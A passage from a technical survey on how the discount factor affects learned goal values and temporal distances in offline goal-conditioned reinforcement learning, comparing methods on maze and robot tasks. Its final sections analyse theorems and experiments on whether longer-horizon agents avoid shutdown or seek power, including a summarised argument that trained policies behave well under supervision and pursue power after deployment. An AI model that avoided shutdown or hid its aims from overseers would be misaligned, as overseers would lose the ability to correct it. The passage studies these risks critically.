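when d is a multiple of n, up to a shift of one long step that depends on when the cost falls. The same formula applies, up to a constant factor, if we keep single steps and raise the discount factor to γ^(1/n). With γ = 0.99 and n = 15, that is 0.9993. Ahn and colleagues therefore trained HIQL with the raised discount factor as well. They also measured how often the value rose along a near-optimal route between states a fixed number of steps apart, which they call order consistency.

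| Maze task | Success: HIQL | HIQL with raised γ | OTA | Order consistency: HIQL | HIQL with raised γ | OTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large maze, exploratory data | 4% | 3% | 75% | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze, short recordings | 2% | 0% | 37% | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Humanoid, large maze, short recordings | 12% | 22% | 57% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
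| Humanoid, giant maze, short recordings | 28% | 2% | 79% | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

Raising γ alone mostly didn't help. In theory, it restores the value differences between distant states, but the network still has to learn them through just as many rounds of bootstrapping. Long steps restore the differences and also reduce the number of rounds. To see this, let γ′ = γ^(1/n). An ordinary n-step target with discount factor γ′ is −(1 + γ′ + … + γ′^(n−1)) + γV. Dividing all values by the constant in brackets gives −1 + γV, which is OTA's target. Apart from states very close to the goal, OTA is therefore equivalent to n-step learning with the higher discount factor γ′, with all values divided by that constant.

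The methods differ near the goal. If a recorded trajectory reaches the goal within n steps, OTA gives its starting state the same value whether the trajectory took 1 step or n. This is acceptable because OTA uses these values only to choose subgoals. Increasing n improved order consistency up to a point, then worsened it.

On the humanoid's giant maze with short recordings, Ahn and colleagues report 79% for OTA and 28% for HIQL, while Dutenhefner and colleagues report 61% and 3%. The exact scores are therefore uncertain, but OTA has a large advantage in both sets of results. Order consistency is an imperfect guide to success. In the second row of the table, HIQL has the order right 91% of the time but reaches the goal in only 2% of attempts.

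### Several time scales at once

OTA needs a different n for each environment. Dutenhefner and colleagues show that no single value works at every distance. Suppose a subgoal is Δ steps closer to a goal that is d steps away. If each long step covers k ordinary steps, reaching the subgoal raises the value by

$$\gamma^{(d-\Delta)/k}\;\frac{1-\gamma^{\Delta/k}}{1-\gamma}$$

As k grows, the left factor approaches 1 because the goal is closer when measured in long steps, and the right factor falls towards 0 because the subgoal and the current state become hard to tell apart. For Δ much smaller than d, the rise is largest when k is about −d log γ. At γ = 0.99, this k is about 1 for d = 100, 5 for d = 500 and 20 for d = 2,000. The effective horizon in ordinary steps, k/(1−γ), is then about d, which matches the rule found earlier from the gap between neighbouring states.

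To test this, they trained separate value functions for different k and measured how closely the rise in value tracked real progress through a maze. In every environment the best k grew with distance to the goal, but it reached only 3 for the four-legged robot, compared with 13 for the humanoid.

GITA trains one value network to learn values at many time scales by giving it the stride k as an extra input. During training, GITA samples k at random, favoring short strides. To train the high-level policy, it computes the weight exp(βA) of each recorded subgoal at k = 3, 5, 8, 13 and 21 and averages the results. At a scale where the subgoal and the current state have nearly the same value, the weight is close to 1, so the scales with a clear signal have the most influence. GITA doesn't need to estimate the distance to the goal.

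| Task | Single policy | HIQL | OTA | GITA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, giant maze, long recordings | 0% | 65% | 70% | 78% |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze, short recordings | 0% | 2% | 29% | 38% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze, exploratory data | 10% | 4% | 62% | 72% |
| Humanoid, giant maze, long recordings | 0% | 12% | 91% | 89% |
| Humanoid, large maze, long recordings | 2% | 49% | 82% | 73% |
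| Robot arm moving one cube | 53% | 15% | 12% | 15% |

Across all its tasks, GITA's average success rate is 25 percentage points above HIQL's and 7 above OTA's, though OTA does better in the humanoid's large maze. On the cube task, a single policy does far better than any of the hierarchical methods. Dutenhefner and colleagues follow OGBench in attributing this to the task's recordings, whose scripted movements can make subgoals ambiguous.

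In the ablations, the variant that did worst on average trained on many values of k without giving k to the network, so it learned a blend of all time scales. In the giant maze for a simple moving point, with long recordings, its success rate was 40%, compared with 82% for the full method. For the humanoid, though, the blend often did about as well.

GITA also requires choosing γ. Dutenhefner and colleagues chose it separately for each task from 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995, and its value also determines how often long strides appear in training. The HIQL scores come from OGBench's default settings, so some of GITA's advantage over HIQL could come from this extra tuning.

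### Contrastive methods

Contrastive methods learn goal values without bootstrapping. They train a network to distinguish states that came later in a recorded trajectory from states drawn at random from the dataset. The discount factor γ determines how the method samples the later states. It picks the state k steps ahead with probability (1−γ)γ^(k−1).

In an endless recording, the chance that the chosen state is more than d steps ahead is γ^d. For d = 100, this is 0.003% at γ = 0.9, 37% at 0.99 and 90% at 0.999. Raising γ therefore changes which examples the network sees, as well as rescaling the learned values. Bootstrapping methods can have a weaker form of the same effect. For example, GITA draws half the goals for its value function from later states in this way, and the rest from the current state and the dataset at large.

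The length of the recordings is a second limit on how far ahead the chosen states can be, and raising γ doesn't remove it. In OGBench's datasets of short recordings, each trajectory for the four-legged robot lasts 200 steps. At γ = 0.99, about 13% of the chosen states would be more than 200 steps ahead in an endless recording, but in these datasets none are. In the giant maze, contrastive learning has a success rate of 0% with these recordings and 16% with long ones.

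Contrastive learning also estimates how the recorded behaviour reaches goals, which may be much slower than the best route, but it avoids the build-up of errors. Park and colleagues partly attribute its strong results in the humanoid's giant maze to this. In Jeon and Lee's comparison, it scores 62% in that maze, while one-step bootstrapping scores 3%. The contrastive score varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 42 points.

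In the ideal case, the network's output for a state s, an action a and a goal g is

$$f^*(s,a,g)=\log\frac{p_\gamma(g\mid s,a)}{p(g)}$$

where p_γ is the probability of picking g as a later state and p(g) is its share of the dataset. Park and colleagues write this as the logarithm of a goal value plus a term that depends only on the goal. That extra term doesn't matter for choosing actions, since the goal is the same for all of them. It does matter if we want to compare or average values across goals.

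### Averaging learned values over goals

One way to estimate how many options an agent has is to average its learned goal values over many goals. Even the exact average favours nearby goals when γ is below 1, and learning adds errors. No study described here tests such averages, so what follows is inferred from these studies' results for single goals.

Suppose there are 1,000 goals. From position X, 20 of them are 10 steps away and the other 980 are 1,000 steps away. From position Y, all 1,000 are 500 steps away, so Y is closer to the goals on average.

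| Average arrival value | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.018 | 0.380 |
| Y | 0.007 | 0.606 |

At γ = 0.99, X has the higher average only because of its 20 nearby goals. Its 980 distant goals together add just 0.00004 to the average. If the network overestimated the value of goals 500 steps away by just 0.012, Y would come out ahead. At γ = 0.999, Y has the higher exact average, but a network that bootstraps one step at a time would have to learn Y's values through a chain of 500 estimates.

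Averaging over many goals removes errors that are independent from goal to goal, but not errors that goals share. A network is likely to make shared errors because it uses the same parameters for every goal. At a practical γ, differences between learned averages therefore probably reflect how reachable nearby goals are, plus any error common to distant goals. The same holds with step costs, where distant goals all have nearly the same value.

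For contrastive values, the result depends on whether we average the network's outputs, f*, or the probability ratios they represent, exp(f*), over goals drawn from the dataset. Ideally, the average of exp(f*) is exactly 1 for every state and action, because the probabilities of all later states add up to one, so it contains no information about the agent's options. The average of f* is higher when later states are spread more like the dataset as a whole. It therefore reflects variety in the recorded behaviour, which may differ from what the agent could achieve.

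Chance can distort the average further. HIQL learns its values from sequences of states without knowing which actions produced them. Park and colleagues, who introduced HIQL, warn that this treats all randomness as if the agent controlled it. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent lands next to a goal or in a dead end. The exact value is about half what it would be if landing next to the goal were certain, but the learned value can be close to the value of the lucky outcome. An average over goals would then be too high in states where luck decides what the agent can reach.

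An agent with accurate values may still fail to reach its goals. In *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026) studied robot-arm tasks in which the learned values put states in nearly the right order. Even with ideal subgoals, a low-level policy had a low success rate when it received them in the compressed form learned for the value function. It did much better with a compressed form learned for choosing actions. The researchers explain the difference with a number line, where the distance to a goal determines its value but not whether to move left or right.

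## Can temporal distance be learned independently of the discount?

In a deterministic world, temporal distance can in principle be learned independently of the discount, because the smallest number of steps between two states doesn't depend on γ. Most methods still learn it through a discounted value, so γ affects how precise the estimate is. When actions have random results, there is no single arrival time to learn, and the definition of distance itself depends on γ.

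### From value to steps

Opryshko and colleagues give a formula for each reward convention. If V is the arrival value, or the step-cost value, the distance is

$$d = \log_\gamma V \qquad\text{or}\qquad d = \log_\gamma\big(1+(1-\gamma)V\big)$$

With exact values, every γ between 0 and 1 gives the same d. With estimated values, the logarithm magnifies small errors, and an error of ε in the arrival value shifts the distance by roughly

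$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{d}\,|\ln\gamma|}$$

For a goal 500 steps away, an error of 0.001 in the arrival value changes the estimated distance by about 15 steps at γ = 0.99 and by under 2 steps at γ = 0.999. The table shows how many steps too short the estimate is when the arrival value is 0.001 too high.

| True distance | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10 |
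| 100 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 500 | 14 | 1.6 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 317 | 2.7 | 11 |
| 2,000 | 1,313 | 7.4 | 12 |

At γ = 0.99, the distance estimate is very accurate up to a few hundred steps, then becomes very inaccurate. At γ = 0.9999, it is off by about 10 steps at every distance, so a goal 10 steps away looks as if the agent has already reached it. The error is smallest when the effective horizon is about equal to the distance d, which is also when the gap between the values of neighbouring states is widest.

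Values learned from step costs have the same problem near their lower limit. At γ = 0.99, a goal 500 steps away has a value of −99.34, and a goal the agent can never reach has a value of −100. If the network outputs −100.1, the logarithm used to recover the distance is undefined. Opryshko and colleagues clip the result to avoid negative or infinite distances.

### When arrival times are random

The arrival value is the average of γ^T over arrival times T. Because γ^T is a convex function of T, Jensen's inequality gives E[γ^T] ≥ γ^{E[T]}. Taking logarithms to base γ reverses the inequality:

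$$\log_\gamma \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{T}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[T]$$

The distance computed from a discounted value is therefore at most the mean of T, and it is smaller than the mean whenever T varies. For γ close to 1, the difference is about (1−γ)/2 times the variance of T.

*GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury et al., 2026) gives an example with a teleporter. A single action sends the agent to A or B with equal probability. The goal is one step from A and ten steps from B, so the trip, including the teleport, takes 2 or 11 steps, and 6.5 on average.

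| | γ → 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance implied by the exact value | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 6.5 |

At low γ only the lucky trip counts, and near γ = 1 both trips count equally. The gap between the implied distance and the average trip length can stay large at ordinary values of γ if the trip length varies a lot. In the earlier chain where the agent needs ten heads in a row, the average trip is 2,046 tosses, but the implied distance is about 314 at γ = 0.99 and 1,119 at γ = 0.999.

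Defining distance as the average number of steps to the goal instead would remove γ, but that average is infinite if the agent has any chance of never arriving. Suppose an agent arrives after 10 steps with probability 1/2 and otherwise never arrives. The distance computed from the discounted value is 79 steps at γ = 0.99 and 703 at γ = 0.999, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Averaging only the successful trips gives 10 steps at any γ but ignores the failures. In a random environment, a finite distance that accounts for failure therefore requires choosing how many steps a failure counts as, and γ is one way to make that choice.

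### Counting steps directly

The simplest way to avoid the discount is to train a network to predict how many steps separate two states in the same trajectory. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) describes how LEXA, a goal-reaching agent from 2021, does this. LEXA imagines trajectories with a learned model and trains the network on pairs of imagined states to predict k/H, where k is the number of steps between them and H is a constant. The agent's reward is the negative of the predicted distance.

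The network is trained without γ, but it learns how long the agent's current behaviour takes to get from one state to another, including detours. It is also trained only on pairs of states where the agent reached the second from the first, so in a stochastic environment it estimates the average time over successful trips.

Some methods treat their output as a step count even though the training target includes γ. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) maps each state to a point, so that the straight-line distance between two points is meant to equal the smallest number of steps between the states. It trains this distance by bootstrapping with a step cost of 1 and a discount factor. The exact solution is the negated step-cost value, which never exceeds 100 at γ = 0.99, so it orders distances correctly but compresses long ones. A straight-line distance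 is also the same in both directions, so it can't represent a move that takes more steps one way than the other.

In *ChronoSRL* (2026), γ mostly sets the unit of distance. The network learns κτ, where τ is the measured time to reach the goal and κ = −ln γ. At γ = 0.999, a distance of 1 means about 1,000 steps. Dividing by κ converts the distance back to steps without magnifying errors as the logarithm does. Changing γ still affects training, because errors larger than one unit count less heavily.

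Goals that the recorded agent never reached are harder for such methods to handle. *ChronoSRL* assumes that these goals are at least W steps away and penalizes the network only for predicting a distance shorter than W. With W = 1,000, these examples can't help the network distinguish a goal 1,500 steps away from one the agent can never reach.

A learned distance also depends on how the goal is defined. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026) tested an undiscounted distance learner on a robot arm that moves a cube. When the goal was a complete state, the predicted distance stayed near its maximum even as the cube reached its target, because the arm, the gripper and all the velocities also had to match. When the goal was only the cube's position, the distance fell as the robot made progress. The learner used no discount in either case, so discounting didn't cause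 the first result.

### Pushing states apart

Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, took a different approach that needs no discount in its objective. A quasimetric is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, d(s,g) ≤ d(s,w) + d(w,g), is zero from any state to itself, and may differ between the two directions. Their method, quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL), uses a network whose structure guarantees these properties. With a cost of 1 per step, it solves

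$$\max_d\; \mathbb{E}_{s,g}\big[d(s,g)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(s,s')\le 1\ \text{ for every recorded step } s\to s'$$

The paper compares this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains until the shortest chain is taut. Each recorded step is a link of length at most 1, so by the triangle inequality, the distance between two states can't exceed the length of any recorded route between them. Maximizing the distances then makes each one equal to the length of the shortest route.

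Wang and colleagues prove that the exact solution is the optimal total cost, without discounting. With a flexible network and step limits that hold to within a small ε, the learned distance matches the true one up to a factor of 1+ε and an error of √ε. This is much better than taking the logarithm, where errors grow exponentially. But the guarantee excludes a share of state pairs proportional to √ε times the average distance, so ε must be very small in environments with long distances.

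The practical implementation reintroduces something like a discount. Maximizing large distances made training slow to converge, so the method gives less weight to distances that are already large, which the paper compares to the discount factor in standard value learning. This weighting doesn't change the solution to the exact problem, because the true shortest distance is the largest allowed for every pair at once. With a real network, the weighting determines which distances the network learns accurately.

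QRL was trained on data from random driving in MountainCar, where a car has to reach the top of a hill, and was also tested on reaching nine other states. On a scale where 100 is perfect planning, QRL scored 86 on the nine states, standard Q-learning 22 and contrastive learning 54. QRL with a distance that was the same in both directions scored 73. Q-learning with a quasimetric network also scored 86, so most of the gain in this small environment came from the triangle inequality and not from dropping the discount. In harder robot-arm tasks, Q-learning with a quasimetric network did much worse than QRL.

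The proof needs deterministic transitions. In the teleporter world, the data contain a step to A and a step to B, so QRL limits both distances to 1. The distance to the goal can then be at most 2, as if the agent could choose to land in A.

### Distances from visits

Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, defined a distance that obeys the triangle inequality even when transitions are random. Contrastive learning estimates how often the recorded behaviour later visits a goal g, with later visits discounted. Using the visit distribution f, the *successor distance* is

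$$d_{\mathrm{SD}}(s,g)=\min_{\pi}\,\ln\frac{f^{\pi,g}(g)}{f^{\pi,s}(g)}$$

The numerator counts visits to g by an agent starting at g, and the denominator counts visits to g by an agent starting at s. Without the numerator, the distance from g to itself generally wouldn't be zero.

To see how this relates to the arrival value, suppose a policy first reaches g after T steps. From then on it visits g exactly as often as if it had started there, but with every visit discounted by γ^T. Therefore

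$$f^{\pi,s}(g)=\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{T}]\;f^{\pi,g}(g)$$

The visits after arrival cancel, so the successor distance is −ln V*(s,g), which is κ times the distance given by the logarithm formula at the start of this section. In a deterministic world, this is κ times the number of steps, so γ only sets the unit. In a random world, γ also determines how much lucky early arrivals count.

Myers and colleagues learned the successor distance with a quasimetric network, plus a separate term that depends only on the goal, which they discarded after training. In a small navigation task, where reaching many goals required combining pieces of different trajectories, their method reached about 80% of goals, compared with about 50% for the best earlier method. For a simulated four-legged robot in a large maze, with varied data, the success rates were 75% for the successor distance, 52% for QRL and 54% for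 contrastive learning. The robot comparison used only small networks.

Because it comes from contrastive learning, this distance still describes the recorded behaviour. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, add two conditions that turn it into the optimal distance. The first is that choosing an action costs nothing, so the distance from a state s to the pair (s,a) is zero. By the triangle inequality, the distance from s is then no larger than the distance after the best action. The second is a one-step update:

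$$d\big((s,a),g\big)\leftarrow -\ln \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e^{-d(s',g)}\big]-\ln\gamma$$

Each step adds −ln γ to the distance d, and the average is over the discounted value e^{−d}. In the teleporter world, this gives 6.4 steps at γ = 0.99. Averaging the distances directly would give 6.5 steps whatever the value of γ, but it would give an infinite distance to any goal that the agent might miss.

The paper proves that repeatedly enforcing the two conditions and the triangle inequality leads to the optimal successor distance for any recorded policy that tries every action in every state. The proof applies to exact distances, but in practice a network satisfies the conditions only approximately. The paper reports gains over contrastive learning on tasks that require combining trajectories, and over quasimetric networks on noisy tasks.

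### Joining two parts of a route

A third family of methods uses the triangle inequality as an update rule. For arrival values, the rule is

$$V(s,g)\leftarrow \max_{w}\,V(s,w)\,V(w,g)$$

starting from 1 when s = g and γ when the agent can get from s to g in one step. In terms of steps, this is d(s,g) ← min over w of d(s,w) + d(w,g), starting from 0 and 1, which is how the classic Floyd–Warshall algorithm finds shortest paths. γ drops out completely when the values are exact. The rule is also fast, because each round can double the length of the routes that the values cover. Ten rounds are enough for 1,000 steps, whereas one-step bootstrapping needs about 1,000.

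When a network estimates the distances, taking the maximum over intermediate states tends to select estimates that are too short. Suppose 1,000 intermediate states lie on equally short routes to a goal 100 steps away, and each combined estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 steps. The shortest estimate will be about 16 steps too short, and the next round of updates will build on that error. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025) found in *Transitive RL* that earlier versions of the rule had success rates of zero on most simulated robot tasks. Their version considers only intermediate states that lie between s and g in a recorded trajectory, and replaces the maximum with a softer preference for high values. It also gives more weight to short distances, because the estimates of long distances depend on them.

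The network still learns arrival values, so γ limits its precision on long routes, as the table at the start shows. Jeon and Lee point out that Transitive RL trains on segments of all lengths in no particular order, so in the worst case its chain of estimates is as long as that of ordinary bootstrapping. Their method, DCRL, avoids this by training on short segments first.

However, the distances that DCRL learns along recorded routes can be too long. Jeon and Lee prove that the excess length of a route is at least the sum of the excess lengths of its two parts. For example, a recording may take the shortest route from s to w, which is 50 steps, and then the shortest route from w to g, which is another 50, when the shortest route from s to g takes 60. The whole recorded route is then 40 steps too long, even though each half is as short as possible. DCRL relies on multi-step bootstrapping to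 find such shortcuts.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, in a random world, the transitive rule converges to the value of the luckiest route, as if the agent could choose the outcome of every random transition. In the teleporter world at γ = 0.99, it gives 0.980 instead of the true 0.938, which means a distance of 2 steps instead of 6.4. More data doesn't help, because the error comes from the rule's starting value of γ, which treats every recorded step as one the agent can repeat at will. Joining two correct values can't cause an overestimate, even with random transitions.

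Transitive RL also never trains on a pair of states that don't appear in the same trajectory. GTRL corrects both problems with a one-step bootstrapped target, which averages over the possible next states and needs no intermediate state. Where both targets exist, GTRL uses the larger one. It also reweights goals taken from later in a trajectory, because the goals from a trajectory that went to A are mostly near A. In the teleporter world, the exact weights would be 0.96 for trips through A and 1.05 for trips through B.

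Chowdhury and colleagues compared the methods on OGBench. Average success rates, in percent, were:

| Tasks | QRL | Contrastive | Transitive RL | GTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes with random teleporters (4) | 14.2 | 21.5 | 32.5 | 42.2 |
| Short recordings to combine (5) | 24.8 | 16.4 | 9.8 | 35.2 |
| Standard deterministic tasks (10) | 12.2 | 38.2 | 55.2 | 72.7 |

The gain of 17.5 points on the deterministic tasks can't come from handling randomness. Most of it seems to come from training on more pairs of states, since removing the goals from other trajectories lowered scores by up to 61 points on those tasks. In the teleporter mazes, a standard one-step method scored 38.0, not far behind GTRL. QRL did badly overall, but it reached 84% in one maze with short recordings, while no other method passed 34%. The experiments didn't include the successor distance.

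### Searching a graph of short distances

An agent can also avoid learning long distances. Opryshko and colleagues take a trained agent and, without retraining it, sample states from its dataset and connect them in a graph whose edge lengths are computed from the agent's values. A shortest-path search then finds a chain of states to the goal, and the agent heads for the farthest state in the chain that it can reach within a set number of steps.

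Building long distances from short graph edges makes the choice of γ much less important. At γ = 0.99, an arrival value that is 0.001 too high makes a 2,000-step distance 1,313 steps too short. If the graph builds the same distance from twenty 100-step edges, with the same error on each, the total is only about 5 steps too short.

The search looks for short routes, so it will find any edge whose distance is badly underestimated, such as one that passes through a wall. Opryshko and colleagues multiply the cost of an edge of length x by 1000^{x/τ} when x is at least a threshold τ. A single hop of length τ then costs a thousand times as much as two hops of half the length. They found that the learned distances violated the triangle inequality by an average of 0.002 to 3.1 steps, depending on the agent, among states that were all within τ of each other. Across all states, the average violation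 was 575 to 588 steps.

| Maze task | HIQL alone | With search on learned distances | With search on straight-line distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving point, giant maze, short recordings | 0% | 81% | 83% |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze, short recordings | 1% | 79% | 60% |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze, long recordings | 65% | 66% | 61% |
| Humanoid, giant maze, long recordings | 16% | 85% | 74% |

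The values of an ordinary discounted agent contain enough information about short distances to plan long routes. However, the search worked nearly as well with the straight-line distance between body positions, so success in these mazes isn't strong evidence that the learned distances are accurate. The search didn't help on robot-arm tasks, whose goals lay outside the recorded data.

Planners that use a learned model of the world need a distance too, and many use the straight-line distance between the model's internal representations of two states. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove that two models can both predict perfectly and still differ on which of two goals is closer, so a model has to learn distance in time separately. In a test with two rooms joined by a door and goals 100 steps away, replacing the straight-line distance with a learned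 quasimetric raised a standard planner's success rate from 13% to 73% with one world model, but changed it from 52% to 49% with another.

### What a distance leaves out

Even a perfect distance doesn't determine POWER at γ = 1. Suppose a world has two states, A and B, and the agent can move from each to the other in one step, so the distance is 1 in both directions. With uniform rewards, POWER at γ = 1 is 2/3 if the agent can stay in either state, 7/12 if it can stay only in A, and 1/2 if it must alternate. A quasimetric is the same in all three cases because it sets the distance from every state to itself to zero.

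The discounted visits to a goal equal the arrival value multiplied by f^{π,g}(g), the number of visits after arrival. POWER depends on both factors, but the formula for the successor distance divides out the second. The goal-only term that Myers and colleagues discarded after training contains this second factor for the recorded behaviour, combined with how common the goal is in the dataset.

If the agent can stay in every state, exact distances are enough to compute POWER at γ = 1 with uniform rewards. It equals n/(n+1), where n is the number of states at a finite distance, including the current one. But learned distances are least reliable for determining whether a distance is finite. With three states, POWER is 3/4 if the agent can reach all of them, however far apart they are, and 2/3 if it can't reach one. If a method only establishes that the third state is at least 1,000 steps away,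 either value could be right.

In a deterministic world, exact distances, like exact arrival values, already determine every connection between different states. The only missing information is whether the agent can stay in each state. Even with that added, to compute POWER we would still have to find the best state to stay in or loop to follow for each reward function, then average the results.

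## Do trained agents seek more power when their horizon is longer?

Trained agents probably do seek more power in some settings when their horizon is longer, but the evidence is thin. A 2023 proof links shutdown avoidance to a high discount factor, under strong assumptions about what training does. In one small grid world, agents that optimise over more steps block a camera more often. A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that changes only the horizon of a trained network and then measures resource gathering, option-keeping or shutdown avoidance. The search didn't cover studies of shutdown and resource gathering in language models.

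### Why the theorems may not describe a trained network

The theorems for optimal policies assume that the agent acts optimally for a known reward function and a known γ. Training a neural network doesn't guarantee this. The training algorithm uses reward to adjust the network's parameters, but the trained network need not have that reward function as its goal. Similarly, γ sets how much credit an action gets for later reward during training, but the network may end up with a different time preference.

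In a May 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner disowned the post's relevance to alignment for the first of these reasons. He expects the post to mislead researchers who haven't absorbed his later essay *Reward is not the optimization target*.

Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for optimal policies and left learned policies to future work. Researchers who still find the theorems useful argue that optimal behaviour is a sensible case to understand first, because some common training algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy under ideal conditions. They add that if a training method would be unsafe at the optimum, its designers need a good reason to expect it to be safe when training stops short of it. This is a fair argument for studying the theorems, but it doesn't show that a particular network is close enough to the optimum for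 them to apply.

Another reply, from Turner and Tadepalli (2022) in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drops the assumption of optimality and considers ways of making decisions that range from optimal to random. They call a decision-maker *retargetable* if rearranging its settings, such as the rewards of different states, can switch its choice from one set of outcomes to another. If many rearrangements switch it towards the larger set and few switch it back, most settings lead to the larger set. The criterion doesn't include γ.

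*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues less formally that trained policies would seek power. It claims that many goals reward power-seeking and that training would reinforce such goals, because a policy that holds them behaves well while it expects supervisors to penalise anything else. After deployment, the policy would seek power more openly.

### Goals that fit the training data

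Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply retargetability to a trained agent and include the discount factor γ in the analysis again. They assume the agent learns some goal, which they model as a reward function that may differ from the one used in training. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in the training states is optimal.

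Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour fits both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When testers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state, where one action leads to shutdown and the others don't. The rewards of states that the agent never visited in training can be anything, so they can be rearranged freely. The proof has three steps:

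1. Suppose shutdown is optimal for some goal in the set. The agent collects the shutdown state's reward once. If it could instead reach some other state and keep returning to it, it would collect that state's reward many times.
2. The discounted number of visits to that other state grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Once it exceeds 1, shutdown can only be optimal if its reward is higher than the other state's.
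3. Swap the two rewards. The agent can now collect the higher reward repeatedly, so shutdown is no longer optimal. If this works for n different states, at least n/(n+1) of the goals make the agent avoid shutdown.

In a deterministic world the condition in the second step is easy to work out. If the agent needs d steps to reach the state and can return to it every c steps, the discounted number of visits is γ^(d−1)/(1−γ^c), which exceeds 1 when

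$$\gamma^{d-1}+\gamma^{c} > 1$$

For a state where the agent can stay, c is 1. Such a state counts at any γ above 0 if it is one step away, above 0.82 if it is ten steps away, above 0.966 if it is 100 steps away and above 0.995 if it is 1,000 steps away. Suppose one room is one step away, ten more are ten steps away and another 100 are 100 steps away. The guaranteed share of goals that avoid shutdown is then 1/2 at γ = 0.5, 11/12 at 0.9 and 111/112 at 0.99.

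These figures are lower bounds, so their rise doesn't prove that the share itself rises. In this setting, though, the share can't fall as γ increases. Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative, so the value of carrying on can only grow with γ, while the value of shutdown stays at a single reward. Any goal that favours carrying on at one γ therefore favours it at every higher γ. None of the theorems for optimal policies guarantees that the share won't fall as γ increases.

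The steady increase depends heavily on how the model treats shutdown. Turner and colleagues let the agent collect the terminal state's reward forever. If the agent chooses between shutdown and one neighbouring room where it can stay, and rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown is optimal for half of all reward functions at every γ in their model. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, the share is (1−γ)/2, which is 5% at γ = 0.9 and 0.5% at γ = 0.99.

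The ban on negative rewards matters just as much. Suppose each step of carrying on gives a reward of −0.01 and shutdown gives a single reward of −0.5. The agent carries on when γ is below 0.98 and shuts down when γ is above it, so in this example a longer horizon makes the agent choose shutdown.

The proof also needs a condition that the paper doesn't list. It assumes that the agent can't get back from the new state to any training state. But the agent may be able to get from a training state to an unvisited one, and then rearranging the unvisited rewards can change what is optimal in training. For example, suppose the trained agent always turns left, towards a reward of 0.8 per step, and the path to the right leads to an unvisited room ten steps further away. A reward of 1 per step in that room is compatible with turning left if γ is below 0.978. Above that, turning left is no longer optimal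 for that goal, so the goal drops out of the set. Raising γ can therefore shrink the set of goals as well as change which actions are optimal for them.

Krakovna and Kramar list their own assumptions:

- the agent learns a goal,
- training picks that goal at random from the compatible set,
- the world has finitely many states and actions,
- rewards aren't negative,
- γ is high, and
- the agent can't reach any training state from the new one.

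The random pick of a goal is the hardest to defend, because networks may learn simple goals, or goals close to the ones their designers wanted, much more often than others. The same problem arises with permutations of a designer's reward function. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* makes the related point that results which need substantial assumptions about an agent's final goals give only limited support to the claim that power is useful for almost any goal.

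The proof uses a single γ throughout, but training doesn't determine the agent's learned time preference any more than it determines the learned goal. Suppose an agent in training passes up a reward of 1 one step away for a reward of 2 twenty steps away. Any discount factor above 0.964 is consistent with that choice, including 1, which means no discounting. In a new situation where the reward is 1,000 steps away, an agent with a discount factor of 0.965 gives it practically no weight, while an undiscounted agent gives it full weight.

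### Training with a discount factor of zero

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether training at γ = 0 reliably produces agents that ignore the future. If it did, designers could at least be sure of a short horizon when they want one. The test uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move.

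| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 1/2 more reward in the current round and 1 less in the next, so cooperating is optimal only when γ is above 1/2. An agent trained with γ = 0 should defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

With REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that raises the probability of actions that led to high reward, agents trained at γ = 0 almost always passed. Many failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training. This method trains many agents in parallel and at regular intervals replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Failures were most common with short intervals and large populations. (The experiments used 10, 100 and 1,000 agents.)

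One cause is that selection between agents works over a longer time than each agent's training. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over an interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. But population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals. Cooperating lowers an agent's current reward, but an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, which raises its current reward. Its reward therefore tends to be higher overall, and selection favours it.

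The same correlation misled Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from average past reward. At γ = 0, 10 of 30 runs settled into cooperating most of the time, but only when the researchers started the agent with an unfavourable memory of defecting and with cooperation as its previous move. From other starts, the agent always learned to defect.

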